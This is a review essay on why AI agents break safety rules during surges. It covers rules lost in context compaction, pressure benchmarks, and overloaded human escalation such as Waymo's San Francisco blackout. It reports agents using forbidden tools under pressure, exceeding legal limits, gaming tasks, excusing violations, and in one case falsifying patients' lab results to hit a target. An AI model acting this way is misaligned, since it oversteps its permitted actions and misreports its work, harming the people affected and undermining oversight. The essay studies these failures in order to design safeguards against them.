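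Violations of company policies, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points, but violations of rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by only 6. A rule to ask before deleting old log files is much more like a company policy, because deleting them is ordinary maintenance.

Two of Chen's other results are relevant to surges. Violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A fixed-length summary probably also has less room for rules when it has to describe a large backlog.

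Chen deliberately used tight summaries, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower than 30%. The rate also varied widely between models, from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Most of that variation probably comes from how the models summarize. When Chen gave one model's summaries to another, agents broke the rule 7% to 13% of the time with GLM-5.1's summaries and 33% to 93% of the time with DeepSeek's. GLM-5.1 itself broke it in 53% of runs with a DeepSeek summary.

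### Missing rules and neglected rules

A rule can also fail while it is still in the text, because the model gives it less weight as the text grows. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage finding that prohibitions weaken in this way as conversations get longer. Compaction happens only when the history is long, so simply comparing behaviour before and after compaction can't rule out that the agent was already starting to neglect the rule.

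Chen and Ying and colleagues edited the summaries to separate the effect of losing a rule from the effect of neglecting it in a long text. They gave an agent the same task and tools with either the full history, a summary that included the rule, or a summary that didn't. Both summaries are short, so neglect in a long text can't explain a difference between them. The table shows the violation rates and, for comparison, those from two tests in which the compactor itself had kept or dropped the rule.

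| Test | Who removed the rule | Full history | Summary with rule | Summary without rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | Compactor | 0% | 8% | 37% |
| Chen, five models | Compactor | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Chen, GLM-5.1 | Researcher | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Ying and colleagues, four tasks | Researchers | 0% | 0% | 87% |

The first two rows show only a correlation, because a compactor that drops the rule may also write a worse summary in other ways. The last two rows are much better evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. The 87% figure comes from four tasks chosen because they had produced many violations. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, with five models and 250 runs, agents broke the rule 62% of the time when the history omitted it and never when the researchers restored it.

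Ying and colleagues always left the rule out deliberately, so their figures are estimates of v_lost and don't show how often real compactors lose rules. They also tested the effect of urgency, for instance by telling the agent that a release deadline was close. In this experiment, urgency had a much smaller effect than losing the rule. When the rule was missing and the forbidden action was available, urgency raised violations from 49% to 61%, though it lowered them slightly for one of the five models.

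These results don't show that neglect is harmless, because Chen's full history for GLM-5.1 was only 5,900 tokens, which is short for an agent on alert duty. The right remedy depends on whether the model neglected the rule or compaction removed it. A larger context window postpones compaction, but the extra text can make the model more likely to neglect the rule.

### Weakened and invented rules

A summary can also weaken a rule so that it permits more than the original did. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure, though its experiments gave weaker evidence for it than for the removal of rules. People who reviewed a sample of the summaries from Zerhoudi and colleagues' study judged that 28% of the rules an automatic check had counted as preserved were weaker than the originals, mostly after the heaviest compression. For example, "Ask an engineer before deleting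 anything" might become "take care when deleting", which would pass a check that looks for key words.

Compaction can also change the description of the task. Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe in detail, the summary contradicted the repeated rule because it had turned a request to suggest deletions into a task of deleting promotional and spam emails.

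Less often, summaries contain rules or permissions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated office and coding tasks, with a complete record of what each agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained an invented restriction, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an invented permission. In one case, a manager approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded it as still valid.

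Replacing the false permissions with neutral filler cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. However, Chu chose that comparison after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. An invented restriction is less dangerous, but in the shop it could lead the agent to send needless questions to an engineer who can answer only one a minute. A check that looks only for missing rules would not catch false permissions or invented restrictions.

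Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' standing instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one that explained where approval requirements come from. This reduced the share of summaries with invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks, and the agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back, word for word, after every compaction. Chen calls this pinning. It reduced violations to zero for all seven models, even when the relevant rule was one of 16, and adds about 47 tokens per compaction. It didn't make the agents overcautious either, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

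Rules that operators write into the system prompt, the block of instructions sent with every call, are already safe from compaction in harnesses that leave that block alone. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules placed there, but it raised violations by 50 points when the same rule came from a user's message and by 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory. An instruction that an engineer types during a surge, such as "don't touch the payments logs tonight", is vulnerable because it arrives as a user's message.

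The harness has to recognise a rule of that kind before it can pin it. Wang and colleagues added a separate step that extracts standing instructions from the history. It kept over 90% of them, and agents followed the instructions 93% to 96% of the time. Asking the compactor to look out for such instructions kept under 40% of them in long chats.

Zerhoudi and colleagues sort every line of the agent's stored knowledge into five types. Their system keeps safety rules and procedures in full, shortens facts and preferences, and drops records of past events first. A program then checks that every rule is still present. After five rounds of compaction, 96% of the rules survived, compared with 10% for ordinary compaction. The tradeoff was that only about half of the facts and preferences survived when the system halved the text.

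The weak point is recognising the rules. GPT-5.4-mini, used as the sorter, identified every rule worded as a command but only 62% of those worded as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Asking it instead whether removing the line could make some action unsafe raised that to 90%, but took about 0.9 seconds per line. In the shop, "these logs are our only copy" is a rule of this kind, and is easy to mistake for an ordinary fact.

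Sometimes the rules themselves don't fit in the shortened history. In the small share of configurations most crowded with rules and procedures, the system reported failure 28% of the time and produced no shortened version. Without the check, the same configurations lost more than half of their rules without reporting it. Pinning also can't preserve a limit that nobody has stated. Chen shows that someone who can put text into an agent's history can deliberately make the agent lose a rule.

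### Checking the summary against the agent's next steps

In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that about 90% of the task failures caused by compaction happened because the summary left something out. Their system, also called Slipstream, lets the agent keep working from the full history while another process writes the summary. A language model then checks the summary against the steps the agent took in the meantime, typically two to four, and adds anything those steps relied on that the summary lacks. On coding and web research, this raised the task completion rate by up to 8.8 percentage points. It also cut total time by up to 39.7%, because the agent no longer had to wait for the summary.

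These gains are in task success, and the method seems poorly suited to preserving safety rules. If the agent is restarting servers while the summary is being written, its next three steps don't depend on the deletion rule, so the comparison won't detect that the rule is missing. Slipstream also needs room in the context window for the agent to keep working, and that room is scarcest when alerts are arriving quickly.

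### Removing old material without summarizing

Another approach, described in *Beyond Compaction* (Semenov and Dorofeev, 2026), deletes old work instead of summarizing it. The agent marks where each piece of work begins and ends and whether that work gathered information or made changes. When the session gets too long, an ordinary program deletes the oldest finished work, starting with changes whose results are already saved elsewhere. The program never deletes a user's messages, and no summary rewords them, so a rule typed by an engineer stays exactly as written.

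An agent using this method did 89 terminal tasks in one continuous session and got 68.25% of them right, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. Semenov and Dorofeev didn't measure whether it followed safety rules.

The drawbacks would be greatest in a surge. If the agent mislabels its work, the program can delete material the agent still needs. When the limit was lowered to 50,000 tokens, tasks took up to twice as long because the agent kept rereading files it had lost. When a session stays close to its limit, deletions also change the text too often for servers to reuse stored results, which slows the agent when it is already behind. If the shop's harness delivers alerts as user messages, the program can't delete those either, so 300 alerts could fill the space by themselves.

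### Enforcing rules in software

A rule that ordinary code enforces doesn't depend on the agent's history. For example, the tool that deletes files could refuse to run unless an engineer has approved that particular deletion. The closest measured evidence comes from 600 runs by Ying and colleagues in which the forbidden action wasn't available. The agent committed no violations in these runs, although it had lost the rule in half of them.

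This works only for limits that a program can check. It can easily enforce "ask before deleting" but not "don't alarm customers unnecessarily." The block also has to cover every way of getting the same result. Yue's agent was running terminal commands, and an agent with a terminal can delete a log file without calling the official deletion tool. An agent that no longer has the rule in its text may also waste several turns trying to get around an unexplained refusal, so it makes sense to pin the rule as well.

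Pinning alone can't prevent violations by an agent that still has the rule in its context. In the first six tasks that Ying and colleagues tested, agents with the rule intact took the forbidden action in 9% of the runs where that action was available.

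## Safety rules broken to keep up

An agent can break a rule that is still in its context and that it can repeat correctly when asked. Compaction doesn't explain such a failure. During a surge, a more likely explanation is that following the rule takes time the agent needs for other waiting events.

### A penalty that works only on quiet nights

Suppose a developer trains the shop's agent with a score. (The figures in this example are invented.) The agent earns 2 points for each alert it handles and loses 5 whenever it deletes files without asking. Asking takes as long as handling three alerts.

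On a quiet night, no other alerts are waiting, so the agent gains nothing from the time it saves by not asking, and it loses 5 points for breaking the rule. During the surge, it can use that time to handle three more alerts, worth 6 points in total. Breaking the rule then earns it a net 1 point, although the rule and the penalty haven't changed.

In general, breaking the rule pays when

n × v > q × P

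where n is the number of extra events the agent can handle in the time it saves, v is the value of each, P is the penalty, and q is the share of violations that somebody notices. If the engineers are so busy with the storage fault that they notice only half of the violations, the expected penalty falls to 2.5 points, and two extra alerts are enough to make the shortcut pay.

When alerts arrive more slowly than the agent can handle them, n is zero, because the agent will get to every alert anyway and the shortcut only reduces the wait. A developer who tests the agent at eight alerts a minute could therefore see it follow every safety rule and still learn very little about what it does at 30.

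The value of the extra alerts also depends on the size of the surge. An agent that triages well handles the most valuable alerts first, so any extra ones it handles are the most valuable of those left. If it can handle 10 alerts a minute and 12 arrive, the two left over are probably trivial, but if 100 arrive, the 11th most important may be serious. A penalty that is high enough for a mild surge can therefore be too low for a severe one, which makes penalties harder to set in training.

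The example exaggerates the gain from the shortcut by treating alerts that the agent doesn't reach during the surge as lost. The agent may handle them an hour later, in which case the shortcut only prevents a delay. A language model may also never make this calculation. If its training included no surges, it was never rewarded for the shortcut, but it also never practiced keeping the rule when that meant falling behind.

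No published experiment appears to have varied the length of an agent's queue and counted how many safety rules the agent broke. The available evidence comes from people under heavy load and from agents under other kinds of pressure.

### Hand hygiene in busy hospitals

Hospital staff are supposed to clean their hands between many tasks. Like asking before deleting, this takes a moment each time, and skipping it usually has no visible consequence.

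In *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, Chang, Schweizer and colleagues (2022) analysed 42,349 occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands, recorded in a study of intensive care units in 2005 and 2006. Staff did so about 40% of the time until the workload reached about 30 occasions an hour, after which compliance fell steeply. An earlier study they cite, with data from 1994, found a decline starting at only 10 occasions an hour, so 30 is unlikely to be a fixed human limit.

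The cause of the decline is hard to identify because busy periods differ from quiet ones in more than workload. Physicians accounted for a larger share of the occasions for hand cleaning when workload was high, and they cleaned their hands less often than nurses at every workload. That alone can lower average compliance, even if nobody's behaviour changes. For example, if nurses comply 50% of the time and physicians 30%, raising the physicians' share from 10% to 40% lowers overall compliance from 48% to 42%.

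In the intensive care units, Chang and colleagues found that nurses' compliance did not change significantly between low, medium and high workloads, while physicians' compliance rose with workload. Overall, the odds of compliance were 13% lower at high workloads than at low ones, but only 7% lower after adjusting for type of staff, glove use and whether the patient was in isolation. If compliance started at 40%, these would be drops of about three and two percentage points. The busiest periods also involved more work with open wounds and sterile equipment, so the care may have been harder to interrupt.

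*High Bed Occupancy Rates in Internal Medicine Departments* (Saad, Henig and colleagues, 2026) measured load by how full the wards were. It covered 12,736 occasions in nine departments of a Tel Aviv hospital between 2017 and 2019. Staffing was fixed, so fuller wards meant more patients per staff member. Overall compliance was 78.3%, and it fell by about 2% of its value for each 10% rise in occupancy. At that rate, going from 90% to 130% full would lower compliance from 78% to about 73%.

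The decline was significant among physicians and healthcare assistants but not among nurses, although the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Saad and colleagues suggest that nurses' training and professional norms help them keep the habit. The study had no data on which patients were in isolation. The hospital counted occupied beds at midnight, while observers watched staff in sessions of about 20 minutes. They watched openly, and people tend to comply more when they know somebody is watching.

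Both studies are about human staff, not AI agents, and neither can distinguish people who chose to skip a step from people who forgot it. They suggest that workload has a modest effect on violations. In the intensive care units, staff missed the required step on about 60% of occasions even when workloads were low, so most violations had a cause other than high workload.

### When the safe tool keeps failing

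*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) puts agents under pressure directly, in 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI systems that spread or protect themselves. In each, the agent has a task and two tools that could complete it. One is safe, and the instructions forbid the other and explain the harm it would do. The safe tool returns an error every time, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in anything the agent did.

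The agent then gets up to 12 messages, each more insistent than the last. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own survival, offers of more power, or hints that nobody is checking. The senders rise in rank from automated systems to executives and board members. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or has resisted every message.

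The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same function and warning.

| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
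| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

The models understood the rule. When Sehwag and colleagues asked them whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in over 99% of cases on average.

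The rise from 18.6% to 46.9% partly reflects extra chances to break the rule, though, because the agent gets 13 chances in a run with all 12 messages and only one in the baseline. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios without pressure. If it had an independent 4.7% chance of doing so at each of the 13 stages, it would use the tool in 1 − 0.953¹³, or 47%, of runs. The measured figure was 46.1%. For ten of the other models, the same calculation predicts more violations than Sehwag and colleagues found. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly exceeded its predicted rate, with 77.8% against 39%.

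The stages aren't independent, since a model that has refused once will probably refuse again, so repetition must explain less of the rise than this suggests. There is also some evidence that the content of the messages matters, because many violations came immediately after a new message and models often cited the pressure as their reason. Runs with 12 neutral reminders in place of the pressure would show how much of the rise comes from repetition and how much from pressure.

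The last column is probably the most relevant to the shop. Deleting old log files sounds like housekeeping, so the tool's name would do little to warn the agent. Sehwag and colleagues gave a tool for forcing extra access privileges a name about enabling a "direct log access mode", which made the danger less obvious without reducing it.

### Targets that the agent can't meet honestly

All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and results for newer models on the same test are hard to find. Two similar benchmarks cover newer models, and both pressure the agent with a performance target.

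The updated test in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models 40 workplace tasks. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The agent can invite those 30 and miss the target. MiniMax-M2.7 instead overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25 patients and described the original values as likely data entry errors.

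Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 committed them in 21.2% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 43.8% and Grok 4.20 in 62.8%. The average across the 12 models was only slightly higher when the prompt demanded the result (33%) than when it described the target as desirable (29%). So a response-time target on the shop's dashboard might be enough to lead an agent to break safety rules, even without an order to meet it. But every version of the test included a target, so the test can't show how many of these violations the target caused.

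In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), eight models each managed an investment portfolio for 30 periods, with a legal limit on how much they could put into one asset. The target return rose after every tenth period, while in a matched set of runs it stayed at its first level. No model broke the limit during the first ten periods. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and on average 87.5% of the models' trades broke the limit. In the matched runs, no trade broke it in any period.

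These rates leave out periods when the agent did nothing. An agent that declined to trade in seven periods and broke the limit in the other three would score 100%, so 87.5% overstates how often the models broke the limit when they had the chance. The comparison with the matched runs is still good evidence that the impossible target caused the violations.

The same models could behave quite differently with another rule. In a second task they set wages, and the final target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4 had broken the limit in the investment task in every trade it made after the target rose, but it never paid less than the minimum wage, and neither did GLM-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other five models paid legal wages for the first 20 periods, but in the last ten, when the target was below the minimum, they underpaid in 47% to 100% of their decisions. Underpaying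 workers may be easier to recognise as wrong than exceeding a percentage. If so, "ask before deleting" is more like the investment limit, because breaking it is less obviously wrong.

Ling and colleagues raised the target while the agent's abilities stayed the same. A surge instead makes the same target harder to reach. Suppose the shop's agent has to keep its backlog from growing, and can handle 10 alerts a minute with its checks or 15 without them. If 12 alerts arrive each minute, it can meet the target only by skipping checks, and if 30 arrive, it can't meet it even by skipping them. An agent scored only on whether it meets the target therefore has the most reason to skip checks in a mild surge, but one that earns points for each alert it handles has a reason to skip them in a severe surge too.

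### Reasoning and excuses

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) first tested agents without any urgent messages. It either extended a travel-planning benchmark task to more than 50 steps or made the tools unreliable, with temporary errors and incomplete output. Both changes lowered the share of requirements that the agents met, particularly explicit ones such as a budget. These conditions resemble a surge of events more closely than a threatening email does, but an agent that exceeds a budget after 50 steps may simply have lost track of it.

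In the main experiment, Jiang and Tang gave the agent tasks that conflicted with its rules. For example, a traveller urgently needs to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the rules forbid flying. In one run the agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, retried several times, and then booked a flight "as an exception". When the request had no urgent wording, the agent ran into the same problem and refused.

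Adherence in the table is the average share of applicable rules the agent satisfied at each step. Success includes goals the agent reached by breaking rules, as well as justified refusals of impossible tasks. GPT-4o also rated, from 0 to 5, how far each model's reasoning made excuses for a violation.

| Model | Adherence, low to high pressure | Success, low to high pressure | Excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
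| Qwen3-8B | 43% to 32% | 13% to 9% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% to 33% | 12% to 12% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% to 40% | 48% to 50% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% to 47% | 66% to 59% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71% to 55% | 61% to 69% | 4.6 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that stronger reasoning helps a model justify its violations, and that weaker models mostly just forget the rules. The scores fit that account, but they come from only five models, which differ in much more than reasoning. GPT-4o also gave the highest score to itself. A fluent excuse doesn't prove that reasoning caused the violation, since a model that writes better explanations will also write better excuses.

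The claim that agents trade safety for success has mixed support. Under pressure, GPT-4o succeeded more often but kept fewer rules, and Llama 3 70B changed very slightly in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at both. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking, found a pattern like GPT-4o's in GPT-5.2. Under combined pressure, GPT-5.2's completion rate rose from 57% to 75%, and it gamed its tasks more than in any other condition. Grok-4-fast had the fewest violations and the lowest completion rate, because it gave up on hard tasks. With ten runs per condition, the differences between conditions are only suggestive.

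Asking the agent to review its own plan for violations didn't help. GPT-4o's adherence under pressure fell from 54.5% to 52.9%, and its excuses got slightly more elaborate. Repeating the rules prominently raised Qwen3-32B's adherence from 33% to 41% but didn't help GPT-4o.

Jiang and Tang's main remedy, pressure isolation, keeps urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the agent that makes the plan. With it, adherence under pressure rose from 47% to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 54.5% to 56.1% for GPT-4o and from 33% to 35% for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's gap between low and high pressure narrowed from 13 points to 5, but mainly because its adherence under low pressure fell. In the shop, isolation would also keep the planner from seeing the backlog, so it couldn't decide what to handle first.

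### Which features of a situation matter

In *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tried to measure such influences separately. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from the chief executive. They varied 12 features of these situations independently and at random, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. The random variation let them estimate each feature's effect because the effects of the other features average out.

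They express effects as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and their statistical model multiplies the odds by a fixed amount for each feature present. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the work, reports that giving the AI a goal of its own multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5, as does a conflict between its goals and people's. If an AI misbehaves 10% of the time, one of these features raises that to about 14%, and both together raise it to 20%.

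Instructions also had large effects. Models misbehaved less when told not to do things that people would disapprove of, and more when encouraged to act independently rather than consult someone. Threats to the AI had less consistent effects, and whether a person would review its actions made little difference. The small effect of review is some evidence against the penalty example, in which the chance of being noticed is half of the calculation.

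The 12 features did not include workload, a deadline or the length of a queue. The closest was the amount of irrelevant material in the text the agent read. With more of it, Anthropic's models misbehaved more and Meta's misbehaved less, while Google's barely changed and OpenAI's showed mixed results. This variation suggests that a crowded text is not enough on its own to make agents break rules. But the agent didn't have to act on the extra material.

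One of the simulated workplaces is similar to the shop. An AI security analyst reviews a batch of alerts, including one about an AI copying itself out of the company's systems, which the analyst should escalate. However, no more alerts arrive while the analyst works. Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their scenarios to get models to misbehave at all, and some models wrote that they were probably in a test, so the misbehavior rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

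### Pressure without a queue

None of these experiments gave an agent more events than it could handle. In the test by Sehwag and colleagues, the safe tool never works and the pressure comes from messages. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that they apply pressure through text and that some of their tasks are impossible within the rules. A sceptic could say that such tests show what an agent does when an insistent boss gives it an impossible job, which is a different problem from a long queue.

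This is a good reason not to apply the percentages to the shop. An executive who demands a result within the hour is also telling the agent what the company wants, and the model may treat that as permission to bend a rule, which it doesn't get from three hundred alerts. An overloaded agent can also nearly always keep the rule and get less done, for example by leaving the disk warnings in the queue until the engineer answers.

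Still, the test conditions resemble a real surge in some ways. A language model learns about a surge largely through text, such as timestamps, a count of open alerts and complaints from customers, and people do send urgent messages during an outage. A surge can also make the safe option unavailable for a while. If 40 questions are already waiting for an engineer who answers one a minute, a question about a disk that will fill up in 20 minutes gets its answer too late, so asking is no more use for that disk than the broken tool was. Agents could break rules even more often in a surge than in these tests, because they have to notice that a rule applies while hundreds of other things need attention.

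In an AOS-Bench test, GLM-5.3 exceeded its memory allowance more often when Zhu and colleagues released all its jobs at once. If the timing of the jobs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. This is the closest thing to a measurement of rule-breaking under a real queue, but it is a related test at best, because the allowance was a resource limit rather than a safety rule and the agent may have misjudged how much memory the jobs needed.

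A test with a real queue would leave the safe route open and vary only how fast events arrive. An agent that kept the rule could still do its task but would leave some events unhandled, and researchers could vary how many. They could also distinguish explanations that the present tests mix together. An agent that weighs saved time against a penalty should keep the rule until events arrive faster than it can handle them, then start breaking it. If urgent wording causes the violations, an urgent message should produce as many with an empty queue as with a full one. An agent that loses track of the rule in a crowded text should break it even when doing so saves no time.

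## Asking humans for help when every agent asks at once

The shop's deletion rule works only if an engineer answers. Many safety arrangements for agents also end in escalation, where the agent passes a decision to a human. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes how this usually works for coding agents. Software classifies each proposed action and holds the risky ones until a person approves or rejects them. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by Boris Tane, who runs a company in this field, to put agents on call for software faults and have them page a person only for something "genuinely novel".

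Escalation is attractive because an agent only has to recognize that it might be wrong, not know the right answer. It also requires few staff if each agent seldom asks, since one person can cover many agents. Waymo's driverless taxis, for example, ask remote staff for advice when they are unsure. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of these assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles.

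Such a ratio assumes that the cars need help at different times, so that somebody is usually free.

### How a shared cause fills the queue

In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles each make one request an hour, and 50 staff can each answer 30 an hour. Together the staff can answer 1,500 requests an hour, so they are busy two thirds of the time. If the requests are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32, and a total of 1,500 would be nearly 16 standard deviations above the average. In the standard queueing model for 50 staff, only about one request in 200 has to wait.

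Then the traffic signals fail, and every vehicle makes three requests an hour. The staff receive 3,000 requests an hour and can answer 1,500, so the backlog grows by 1,500 every hour. A request made one hour into the surge waits another hour for its answer. The staff had ample spare capacity for random variation in requests, but it helps very little when a single failure makes every vehicle ask at once.

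The backlog grows this fast only if agents keep making new requests while they wait for old answers, as a software agent with several tasks might. A car that stops until it gets an answer can't ask again. With B cars waiting, the rest make 3 × (1,000 − B) requests an hour, and the queue stops growing when that equals capacity:

3 × (1,000 − B) = 1,500, so B = 500

Half the fleet is then stationary at any moment, and each request takes 20 minutes. About 300 cars would be stationary within the first 20 minutes. A manager who watched only the queue's length would see it level off and might think the staff were coping.

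Researchers studied this kind of staffing problem well before it caused trouble in public. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a remote support centre that receives requests from autonomous vehicles in large groups, and mentions dense platoons of vehicles as one possible reason.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 pm and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak two hours later. Traffic signals went dark across the city.

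Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car still asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely cross, and waits for the reply. The assistant doesn't drive the car, and the car's software can reject the advice.

Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals. At around 3 pm Waymo started calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At around 5 pm confirmation requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, told cars to pull over and park, and brought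 them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion, but even if all of them had been at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop. The cars' basic rule for dark signals seems to have worked, but the minority of cases where the cars were unsure was enough to overwhelm the staff.

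*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo blocked its way. Another Waymo held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

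Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm to get cars moved. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one call took 53 minutes. A passenger interviewed in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home. The blackout had therefore overloaded at least three of Waymo's queues for human help, and extra remote assistants would have directly relieved only one.

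### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. By this account, the procedure was sound for a small fleet, but nobody had revised it for a large one. That fits the calculation above but doesn't explain every stop. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well before the requests surged, found a Waymo blocking traffic.

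Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, says a blackout is not an unusual case, since California often loses power. Waymo later attributed the delays to the backlog, though experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection.

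Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates about another contributing cause. If Waymo had no good way to sort and assign requests beyond its capacity, delays could have grown far longer than the staff shortage alone would explain. He points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival may then clear a blocked car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for help. Freeing the front car first would release several at once, much as fixing the shop's storage unit clears 250 alerts. Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had since created a triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

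Outsiders can't check most of this. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number three weeks later but didn't say how long the stops lasted. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to say how often people help their cars. Without that rate, nobody outside Waymo can work out how close its 70 assistants are to their limit on an ordinary day.

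### When stopping stops being safe

A fallback state is what an agent enters when it can neither proceed nor get an answer. Stopping is often a good fallback for a single car, because other traffic can usually drive around it.

Suppose an ambulance has to travel ten blocks of a street with two lanes in its direction. In each block, each lane has a probability p of containing a stopped car. A block is impassable only if both lanes do, so the chance that the route is blocked somewhere is

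1 − (1 − p²)¹⁰

The chance that the route is blocked is 0.1% when p is 1% and nearly 10% when p is 10%. Ten times as many stopped cars make a blockage almost 100 times as likely, because the first stopped car in a block takes up the space that made stopping safe. The formula also treats the stops as independent, but in a blackout they cluster at the same dark intersections, which makes blockages more likely there. The stopped cars then cause congestion, which creates more odd situations for other cars to ask about.

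Smith argues that pausing in an active traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't stop, shouldn't count as a safe fallback. Pulling over is better, and several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars often do this when they can't get help in time. But a car may need free space at the kerb to pull over, and sometimes advice on how to reach it.

Software agents could cause a similar pile-up, though no published experiment appears to have tested this. Suppose the shop runs 30 copies of its agent, and each takes a different one of the shop's 50 servers out of service for repair, then waits for an engineer's permission to continue. Customers wouldn't notice one missing server, but losing 30 would probably bring the shop down, even though every copy did what its designers considered safe. It would be better for each copy to put its server back before waiting, or to stop taking servers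 out once a few are missing. The second option requires each copy to know what the others are doing.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The operator of the 1,000 cars could hire more people. Keeping up with 3,000 requests an hour takes more than 100 staff, who would then be busy less than a third of the time on a normal day. The main risk is that the next surge is larger than the one the operator hired for. If requests rise tenfold, even 300 people aren't enough. On-call staff would cost less, but they would have to arrive before the streets fill up. In San Francisco, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

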